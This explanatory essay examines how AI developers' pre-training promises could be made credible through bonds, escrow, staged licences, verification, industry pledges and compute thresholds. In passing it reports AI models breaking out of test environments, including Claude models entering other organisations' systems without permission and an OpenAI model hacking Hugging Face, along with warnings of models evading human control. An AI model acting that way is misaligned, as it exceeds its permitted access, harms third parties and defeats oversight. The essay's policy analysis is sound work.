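# How AI developers could make commitments before training credible: escrow, bonds, staged licences and attestation

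## What is a pre-training commitment, and what makes one believable?

A pre-training commitment is a promise that an AI developer makes about a model's testing, release or use before starting the training run, the computation that produces the model. It can settle who tests the model, who may use it and when. A large run uses many specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often rent those chips from compute providers, companies that run the data centres. They also answer to governments that may want some control over the model.

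Sixteen companies signed a set of such promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A provider or a regulator may not be able to rely on one, because a developer can announce a promise easily and drop it almost as easily. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed ways to make these promises more credible. A developer could post money that it forfeits if it breaks its promise, or leave an asset with a third party. A regulator could grant permission in stages. Chips could produce records of their own activity, and cryptographic proofs could show what a computation did.

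It helps to have a definite promise in view. Suppose that a developer, before it rents the chips, undertakes the following:

- an outside evaluator tests the model before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff (the test clause);
- the developer does not publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (the weights clause);
- for 60 days the model does not help to build its successor (the waiting clause).

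The 60 days match the lower end of a wait that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has proposed for legislation.

### From the planned run to published weights

A run begins as a plan, in which the developer fixes a quantity of chips, a period of time and a body of data. The usual measure of its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Pre-training comes first: the model reads an enormous collection of text and other data, predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the weights after each error. Reinforcement learning follows. The model now attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. (The "pre-training" in "pre-training commitment" means before all of this, not before the reinforcement learning alone.)

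The developer can then deploy the model internally, putting it to work inside the company. This stage has become more important. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in 2026 that models had gone in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code goes into the next model, which is the reason for the waiting clause. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on the prospect of AI building its own successors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company warned that a model able to evade human control entirely might be two years away.

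Developers usually begin releasing a model to outsiders through hosted access, in which customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The weights stay on those servers, so if something goes wrong, the developer can filter requests, change the model or switch the service off. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control, because anyone can download and run a copy and nobody can recall the copies. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that people who hold the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A thief who copies the weights can cause the same loss of control even if the developer has not published them.

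The clauses of the example promise fall at different points along this path. A breach of the weights clause is public and can't be undone. Customers' access to an untested model is also visible, but the developer can withdraw it. A breach of the waiting clause happens inside the company, where outsiders see little, and the successor keeps whatever help it received. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on building rules into chips, argued that rising training costs offer some protection, because companies become less likely to pay for a model they could never offer to the public. That argument is weaker once internal use is a large part of what the company is paying for. It also doesn't apply to the waiting clause, which concerns a model that the developer may well sell eventually.

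### Why the promise comes before the run

A provider has the most leverage before it gives a developer access to its chips, when it can still refuse or set conditions. It could interrupt the training run later, but it would lose income and harm a customer. Once the finished weights have left its machines, the provider has little to withhold except future business.

Businesses have long put safeguards for both sides in writing before either spends money it cannot get back. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, describes a contract between General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. Before Fisher built capacity that was of use only to General Motors, General Motors agreed to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. Without the contract, General Motors could have waited for the factories and then threatened to buy elsewhere. But the exclusive deal would also have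 let Fisher raise its prices on a captive customer, so General Motors insisted on price protection in the same contract.

A promise is also easier to make before the run, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do and the developer can't tell how much it will have to give up to keep its word. Karnofsky saw a similar advantage in promises that depend on a model's abilities, because people who expect a dangerous ability soon can sign the same text as people who never expect it. But the parties have to write terms for a model that does not exist yet. Pre-training at least had well-known public trends linking computing power to performance. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested to Amodei that reinforcement learning has no publicly known equivalent. Amodei answered that he held the same hypothesis about scaling as in 2017, but that hypothesis is about the direction of progress,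 and a regulator could not use it to predict what a particular model will do.

A developer also has more reason to break its promise once the model is trained. Before the run, a developer that dislikes the prospect of holding back a finished model can decline to build it and keep the money. After the run, the money is spent whatever the developer decides, the model could be earning revenue, and rivals may be about to release theirs.

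### Good intentions and the power to bind oneself

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning policymaker, with a fixed aim and full knowledge of the consequences, will abandon the best plan if free to choose again at each step. Their simplest illustration is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but if people do build, the government's best move is to put up dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then protects them. Announcing in advance that it won't changes nothing, because everyone knows the government will prefer to build the dams once the houses are there.

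In the two-period version of the argument, a policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well society does. The public's first decision, x₁, depends on the policy that people expect later. The best plan therefore picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

By the second period, people have already chosen x₁. A policymaker who does what looks best at that point treats x₁ as fixed and drops the final term, which captures the effect of π₂ on that earlier choice. Kydland and Prescott call the resulting policy consistent, but it is worse than the best plan unless the final term is zero.

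A compute provider can take the place of the public. Its decision to rent out the chips is x₁, and it rents them because it expects the developer to wait for the evaluator. By the time the developer chooses whether to wait, it has already used the chips, so the provider's earlier expectation no longer affects its choice. Regulators face the flood-plain problem. A regulator may threaten to keep an untested model off the market, but a developer will build the model anyway if it expects the regulator to relent once an expensive model exists and customers are waiting.

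In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In one example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he just says he won't pay more, a seller who knows what the house is worth to him won't believe it. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would now really refuse to pay it, and the seller can believe this after seeing the bet.

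Schelling noted that the seller can offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. The device therefore works only to the extent that the holder is hard to reach or has its own reasons not to renegotiate.

Schelling described a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and corporations' "right" to be sued as the power to make one, because nobody would lend to or contract with a company they could not sue. But a party that can enforce a promise can usually also waive it. If the developer's promise runs only to a compute provider, and the provider wants to keep a large customer, the two may find it convenient to ignore the test clause, since the people the test would have protected are not part of the agreement.

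Schelling also saw that compliance is often invisible, as when someone sells a vote in a secret ballot. The parties then have to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about, so the briber pays if the election is won. Compliance with the waiting clause is very hard to observe. Where an agreement can be split into small steps, Schelling thought, each side can test the other's good faith at little risk and stop at the first disappointment. A developer can expand access to a hosted model in small steps, but it cannot publish the weights that way because even the first copy cannot be recalled.

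A newer proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes chips whose owner could commit them to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner could not revoke the rules during that period, and other parties could check that the commitment exists. Owners would renew well before expiry, so that a failure to renew would be a warning. This is an unusually pure form of Schelling's idea because it does not rely on a third party who could be bribed, but it works only if the hardware can resist tampering by its owner.

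### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

Most commitments leave cheating possible but penalise it. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studied how parties to an exchange use "hostages", things of value that one side loses if it behaves badly. He observed that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. A training run fits that description reasonably well. Commitments, in his account, are reciprocal acts intended to protect a relationship, while threats are one-sided attempts to seize an advantage. A known hazard of hostages is that a holder who would profit from keeping one has a reason to contrive a breach.

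*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) models commitment as a simple game. One player decides whether to trust a second, who then honours or abuses that trust. The second player receives R for honouring it and T for abusing it, where T is larger than R. A first player who knows these payoffs refuses to trust, which leaves both players worse off than if trust had been given and honoured. Now suppose the second player first posts a hostage, something worth K to them that they lose if they abuse the trust. If K is greater than T − R, the second player does better by honouring the trust, so the first can safely give it, and the second gains by posting the hostage.

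Raub's simple version assumes that every abuse comes to light. If there is only some probability p of that, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and a self-interested party keeps its promise only if

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × loss if detected.

Suppose that a developer would earn $300 million by keeping the example promise and $500 million by breaking it, so breaking it gains $200 million. If a breach is certain to be detected, any loss above $200 million is enough to deter it. If an outsider would notice only half of breaches, the loss must exceed $400 million. If the model then turns out far better than anyone expected and the gain rises to $600 million, the loss must exceed $1.2 billion at the same detection rate.

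| Chance of detection | Loss needed if the gain is $200 million | Loss needed if the gain is $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than $200 million | more than $600 million |
| 50% | more than $400 million | more than $1.2 billion |
| 10% | more than $2 billion | more than $6 billion |

The figures are invented, but two points hold generally. Raising the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two cuts the penalty needed to deter a breach by four fifths. And a penalty set before the training run, with an ordinary model in mind, may be too small to deter a breach if the model turns out to be exceptional, even though exceptional models most need testing.

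The loss can be reputational instead of financial, since providers, customers and regulators may treat a developer with a bad name worse for years. Raub's discussion of repeated dealings suggests that reputation stops deterring a party when it faces a "golden opportunity" so attractive that no later sanction outweighs it. A developer that believes it has a decisive lead over its rivals could see its position that way. The loss also has to be real. Schelling gives the counterexample of a contractor with no assets, against whom a court can award damages that nobody can collect. Raub notes that posting a hostage can also convey information about a party's intentions, since a party that doesn't intend to cheat gives up little by posting one.

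A breach of the weights clause would almost certainly be detected, but the penalty would come after copies are already circulating, so it is useless unless it deters the first breach. A breach of the waiting clause is less likely to be detected, so even a very large penalty may amount to a small expected loss.

### If-then commitments and verifiable claims

Since about 2023, much of the discussion among developers has been about what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such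 advice, and store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky suggests that these duties start when the dangerous ability looks near, because tests may miss what a model can do with better prompting or further training.

The example promise is blunter because its duties apply whatever the model turns out to be able to do. This avoids disputes over whether the model has met a trigger, but it delays even a harmless model.

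Karnofsky did not expect voluntary if-then commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he looked to outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also defended escape clauses, which let a developer stop complying if a rival who made no such promise is close to building something more capable. This is reasonable, because a promise that only careful developers keep could give careless ones the lead. Under Schelling's analysis of threats, however, any loophole that the other side can see makes a commitment less credible. An escape clause that rests on the developer's own judgement of its rivals is a large loophole, and it would apply in the very kind of race where the promise was supposed to matter.

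A promise needs evidence, whatever its terms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. That evidence can come from institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware. "We have not published the weights" is a verifiable claim, but "We take safety seriously" is not. The waiting clause qualifies only once someone has defined what counts as helping to build a successor. The paper acknowledges that verification is not enough, because some important claims can't be verified and someone must still give developers a reason to behave responsibly. In the inequality, verification raises the chance of detection but does not change the loss.

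When Anthropic floated a coordinated slowdown in 2026, it said that leading developers would have to take part and that there must be a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine. Good evidence of compliance would make sincerity matter much less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found plausible technical methods for verifying compliance but concluded that they need more research, trials and adversarial testing before states can have confidence in them. Whistleblower programmes, by contrast, would offer some assurance with little preparation.

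A modest start is for developers to say beforehand what they are about to do. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things that a company could disclose:

- the expected start and end dates of the run;
- the expected computing used, in FLOP;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
- the expected capability of the model and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
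- the company's plan for monitoring capabilities and risks during training;
- the location, ownership, power source and capacity of the computing cluster;
- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
- the internal and external evaluators, with their resources and the time they will have.

Belfield argues that companies already have all of this information, so disclosing it should cost little compared with the run itself. Outsiders can also check several items against one another. Duration, computing, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion, and a mismatch gives outsiders a reason to ask questions. Belfield accepts that prediction will never be perfect, so the list includes a monitoring plan.

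Who should receive the information depends on the item. Belfield would let the public know that security meets the company's commitments and give the details only to trusted bodies such as the home government. Dates, computing and expected capability are harder because they reveal costs and release plans to competitors, so he would have the commercial harm weighed against the public benefit. He thinks companies can publish the names of their evaluators with little risk, since they tend to disclose them after training anyway. Those names are the most valuable item for the test clause, because if a developer has named its evaluator and promised it six weeks, outsiders can later find out whether the evaluator got them. Belfield does not discuss giving the information to compute providers, so a provider that wanted it would have to ask while it could still withhold its chips.

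## What have developers promised, and have they kept to it?

Seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. They also promised to share what they learned about dangers with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and their own employees, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining promises covered labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on what each model can and cannot do, research into risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

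These were partly pre-training commitments, because the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released. They were weaker than the example promise. The companies tied testing to public release, so their own staff could use an untested model. They promised to protect any weights they kept secret, but not to keep any secret. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, and companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments.

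The companies that signed in Seoul in 2024 went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework describing the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the model's risks below that level. This is roughly Karnofsky's if-then commitment. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and a breach would again damage only its reputation. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

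### What the companies could show for the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight promises, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 pairs of company and question, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

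The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The figure in the body of the paper is 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the 17% in the abstract.) No company showed all three measures the researchers looked for: cybersecurity for the weights, an insider-threat programme and limits on which staff can access the weights. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

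On the test clause, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every area of risk named in the pledge. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A company that scored zero in this study had not shown that it kept a promise, but it may still have kept it. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about how they protect weights, since a full description would help a thief. But for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some of the high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made media, many of them because they make no sound or images. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working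 with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies would have done the same things without the pledges. They recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months.

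### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. It goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

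- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They had reason to, because Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

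On paper this improves on 2023, because someone now has the job of checking. But the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and there is a separate problem of how independent such an auditor can be. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start, and the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

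In October the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same day, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

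Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, which makes the pledge to name one a verifiable claim, as Brundage and colleagues use the term. It is harder to say what would count as failing to "aim to" hold a meeting. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

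The accord would do little for someone relying on the example promise. An auditor can find a company's controls in good order without testing its next model, and none of the four layers requires the company to wait for a test before its staff use the model. As Mascellino describes them, the layers also do not restrict publishing weights or using a model to build its successor. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute providers, have not signed the accord.

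### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the much harsher charge that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over the previous two years, with no external standard to stop them. ARI made the charge in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* to argue for mandatory federal standards, and it described no individual cases. Anthropic has sometimes broken promises while they were in force, but it has much more often rewritten them before they fell due.

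Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version set out levels of model ability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. As late as May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

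The breaches Anthropic has admitted are small. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, though it considered the policy ambiguous on that point. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing them.

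The rewriting went much further:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Original policy, with the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Longer interval between tests; more flexibility in how Anthropic runs them |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders; the earlier exemption was narrower |
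| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, with public roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changes to how Anthropic updates its reports on individual models |
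| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Keeps the structure introduced in 3.0 |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and version 3.2 gave outsiders more say. But version 3.0 changed the kind of promise Anthropic makes by separating what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its safety roadmaps set public goals against which it will grade itself, but it states that these are not hard commitments.

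Anthropic argued publicly that the danger to society depends on what all the developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also said from the beginning that it would keep revising the policy.

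The argument may well be right, but it doesn't help a provider that rented out chips because of the earlier promise. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker also has good reasons each time it chooses again. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under five months of 2026, so the policy could change more than once during a long training run.

Anthropic's remaining promises are mostly about disclosure. It publishes risk reports and has promised that at least one disinterested outside expert will review those for its most capable models. It also plans to log all critical internal AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems. An outsider would need records like these to check the waiting clause, but Anthropic intends them for its own use.

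The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, focuses on three areas of dangerous ability, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. When OpenAI published it, the company announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge any adjustment, assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

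Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make its previously mandatory tests for disinformation voluntary. In a separate, later document on its legal duties, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

In the clause, OpenAI announced only that it may loosen a safeguard, so the clause alone does not show that it broke a promise. Duball relays a more serious report from The New York Times, which had seen company emails. According to that account, OpenAI staff gave warnings about security that went unheeded months before one of the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and executives had pressed for faster testing that then lacked adequate security checks. If so, outsiders learned of this from leaked emails after the harm was done, which suggests that the chance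 of detection under a purely voluntary scheme is low.

ARI's charge is therefore well supported against Anthropic, which withdrew its unconditional commitment to pause, but less so against OpenAI. OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards and dropped a mandatory test, but neither change shows that it evaded a requirement in force. For Google, presumably the third company ARI meant, the only support for the charge is ARI's own statement.

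### A model of the race

Both companies appealed to the behaviour of rivals, and game theory can explain why. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing towards a large prize B that takes W rounds of work to reach. In each round a team plays either SAFE, which has a cost c and moves it at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which has no cost and moves it at a higher speed s. The teams also share a small income b each round, in proportion to their speeds. A team that wins by playing UNSAFE has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

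The researchers' simulations used B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If the risk of disaster is 60%, their formulas give a team the following average payoff per round:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays SAFE | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team plays UNSAFE | 61 | 31 |

If its rival is careful, a team gets 51 by being careful too, but 61 by cutting corners, because it then reaches the prize first and keeps all of it. If the rival is careless, the team gets 31 by cutting corners and almost nothing by being careful. Each team therefore does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, and both end up with 31 when they could have had 51. Anthropic's fear of pausing alone is the fear of being the careful team with a careless rival, which is the top right-hand corner of this table.

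The dilemma exists only in a middle range of risk. When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, two safe teams get about B/2W each per round and two unsafe teams get about (1 − p_r)sB/2W each, so mutual caution pays better if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

That does not yet make caution the likely outcome. Han and colleagues assume that teams copy whichever strategy is doing better, and under their conditions this process settles on safe play only if

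p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are at about 33% and 78%. Between them, the racers would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness tends to spread. Above 78%, teams learn to be careful without any help. Below 33%, the racers as a whole do better in the model with fast, unsafe work, and punishing every unsafe team would only hold back useful innovation.

Han and colleagues then let each team offer, before the race and at a small cost, to play SAFE in every round. The commitment takes effect only if both teams agree. A team that stays out can play UNSAFE without punishment. If a team commits and then plays UNSAFE, either its partner or an outside institution can punish it by reducing its speed. In the main simulations, the punishment cuts that team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. A partner that imposes the punishment also loses some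 speed.

This produces five strategies. Some teams commit and keep their word but leave punishment to others. Some commit and then cheat. Some don't commit but play safe anyway, and others don't commit and take risks openly. The fifth type commits, keeps its word and punishes cheats, but plays UNSAFE whenever its rival refuses to commit.

The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who mostly imitated successful strategies and occasionally tried a new one. When the risk was low, open risk-takers dominated. At intermediate risk, the punishing teams dominated much of the range, and at high risk most teams played safe without any commitment. Compared with punishing all unsafe play, voluntary commitments did not hold back low-risk innovation, and they reduced unsafe play in the middle range. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing. But when punishing slowed a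 team as much as it slowed the cheat, some cheats survived.

This is an argument for voluntary commitments that have a sanction attached. The researchers suggest that the punishment could come from legal contracts or from damage to a cheater's public reputation. Punishment in the model also depends on a partner or an institution noticing unsafe play. The signatories of 2023 had no monitor and faced no penalty, so their record doesn't test the model, and the model gives no reason to expect such pledges to work.

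For catastrophic risks, a more important assumption is that a disaster costs the careless team its winnings and harms nobody outside the race. This is how a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as acceptable to the group. If the disaster could kill bystanders, society would want caution in many more cases, and voluntary commitments would leave many of them uncovered because risk-takers may decline to sign. The model also covers a short race between two teams at a time, although Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players.

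### Promises that bind only if rivals are bound

The most successful strategy at intermediate risk is a conditional commitment, in which a team commits only if its rival does too. In the table of payoffs, a team that commits unconditionally gets 0.6 if its rival then plays unsafe. A team that commits conditionally gets 51 if the rival accepts and keeps its word, and 31 if the rival refuses, which is no worse than having no commitments at all. A developer that would never agree to pause alone might therefore agree to pause with others.

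The condition gets both teams to sign but does not stop them from cheating afterwards, because cheating on a careful partner still yields 61, compared with 51 for staying careful. By the inequality in the previous section, the penalty would have to exceed 10 in these units if every breach were detected, and 20 if only half were.

Anthropic's policy includes what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, under which it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, apply from the start, and it may relax them if a rival behaves badly. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards in place, because it promised to confirm the change in risk before adjusting anything. Anthropic would not yet be committed to the stricter measures, because it could not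 be confident about its competitors. OpenAI's wording is therefore more useful to a regulator with little information about the industry, provided that OpenAI judges its rivals fairly.

Commitments may also be hard to start. In the model, both teams answer at the same moment and the commitment takes effect at once. Real developers may each wait for proof that the others have begun, so that none of them begins. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Six companies did sign the September accord on the same day, but its reported terms do not make any company's duties depend on what the others do.

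Some parts of the example promise would work better than others as conditional commitments. Rivals would notice a breach of the weights clause as easily as anyone else. They could also see whether a developer had hired an outside evaluator, but not whether its staff had waited for the results, which is no easier for competitors to check than for a regulator. An agreement among competitors to hold back could also raise antitrust questions. The companies would also have to decide which developers the condition covers. If it covers every capable developer in the world, a single refusal keeps the promise from taking effect. If it covers only a few, a fast rival outside the group can give the members a reason to abandon the promise.

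## What can a promise be tied to before the model exists?

A promise to have a model tested "if it turns out to be dangerous" postpones the argument over whether it is dangerous until after the training run, when the developer has the most to lose. A usable promise needs a trigger, an event that brings the duty into force. Both sides should be able to measure the trigger, and neither should be able to dispute or change the result easily. They also have to agree on the trigger before the model exists.

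Developers and lawmakers have mostly considered four triggers, which become known at different times and to different people.

| Trigger | When the parties can know it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (total FLOP) | Estimated before the run, counted during it | Developer, and partly the compute provider |
| Pre-training loss | Forecast before the run, measured before reinforcement learning starts | Developer |
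| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Developer, and any evaluators it admits |
| Elapsed time | Length fixed in advance, start depends on another event | Anyone who can see the starting event |

### Counting operations

Compute is the easiest of the four to use in advance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Very large runs also cost so much that a high threshold does not affect small companies and universities.

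For a language model, the usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six. (Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and then only those count.)

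A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware gives a second estimate. If the developer rents 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy, they will perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 87 days. A developer that books the same chips for a year evidently plans to use them for other work too.

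The answer still depends on what the parties count. According to the same article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, not earlier trial runs or anything that follows. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used in all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. If the invented model used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP in reinforcement learning, its total would be 6 × 10^25 by the first method and 1.1 × 10^26 by the second, so only the second would put it over a 10^26 threshold.

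That threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 covered the next generation but not the models already on sale. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses 10^25, which is low enough to include GPT-4 and its nearest rivals. President Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 to define the models they cover.

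Both numbers were round figures set near the frontier of their day, not at a point where models become dangerous, and the frontier has since moved. The journal article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, by December 2026 a developer would need about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve when Biden signed the order. The article therefore recommends using compute as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the threshold.

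### Frontier models under the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a broader definition of training compute would not put these models above that threshold. A reply there pointed out that the largest models could still have exceeded it, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

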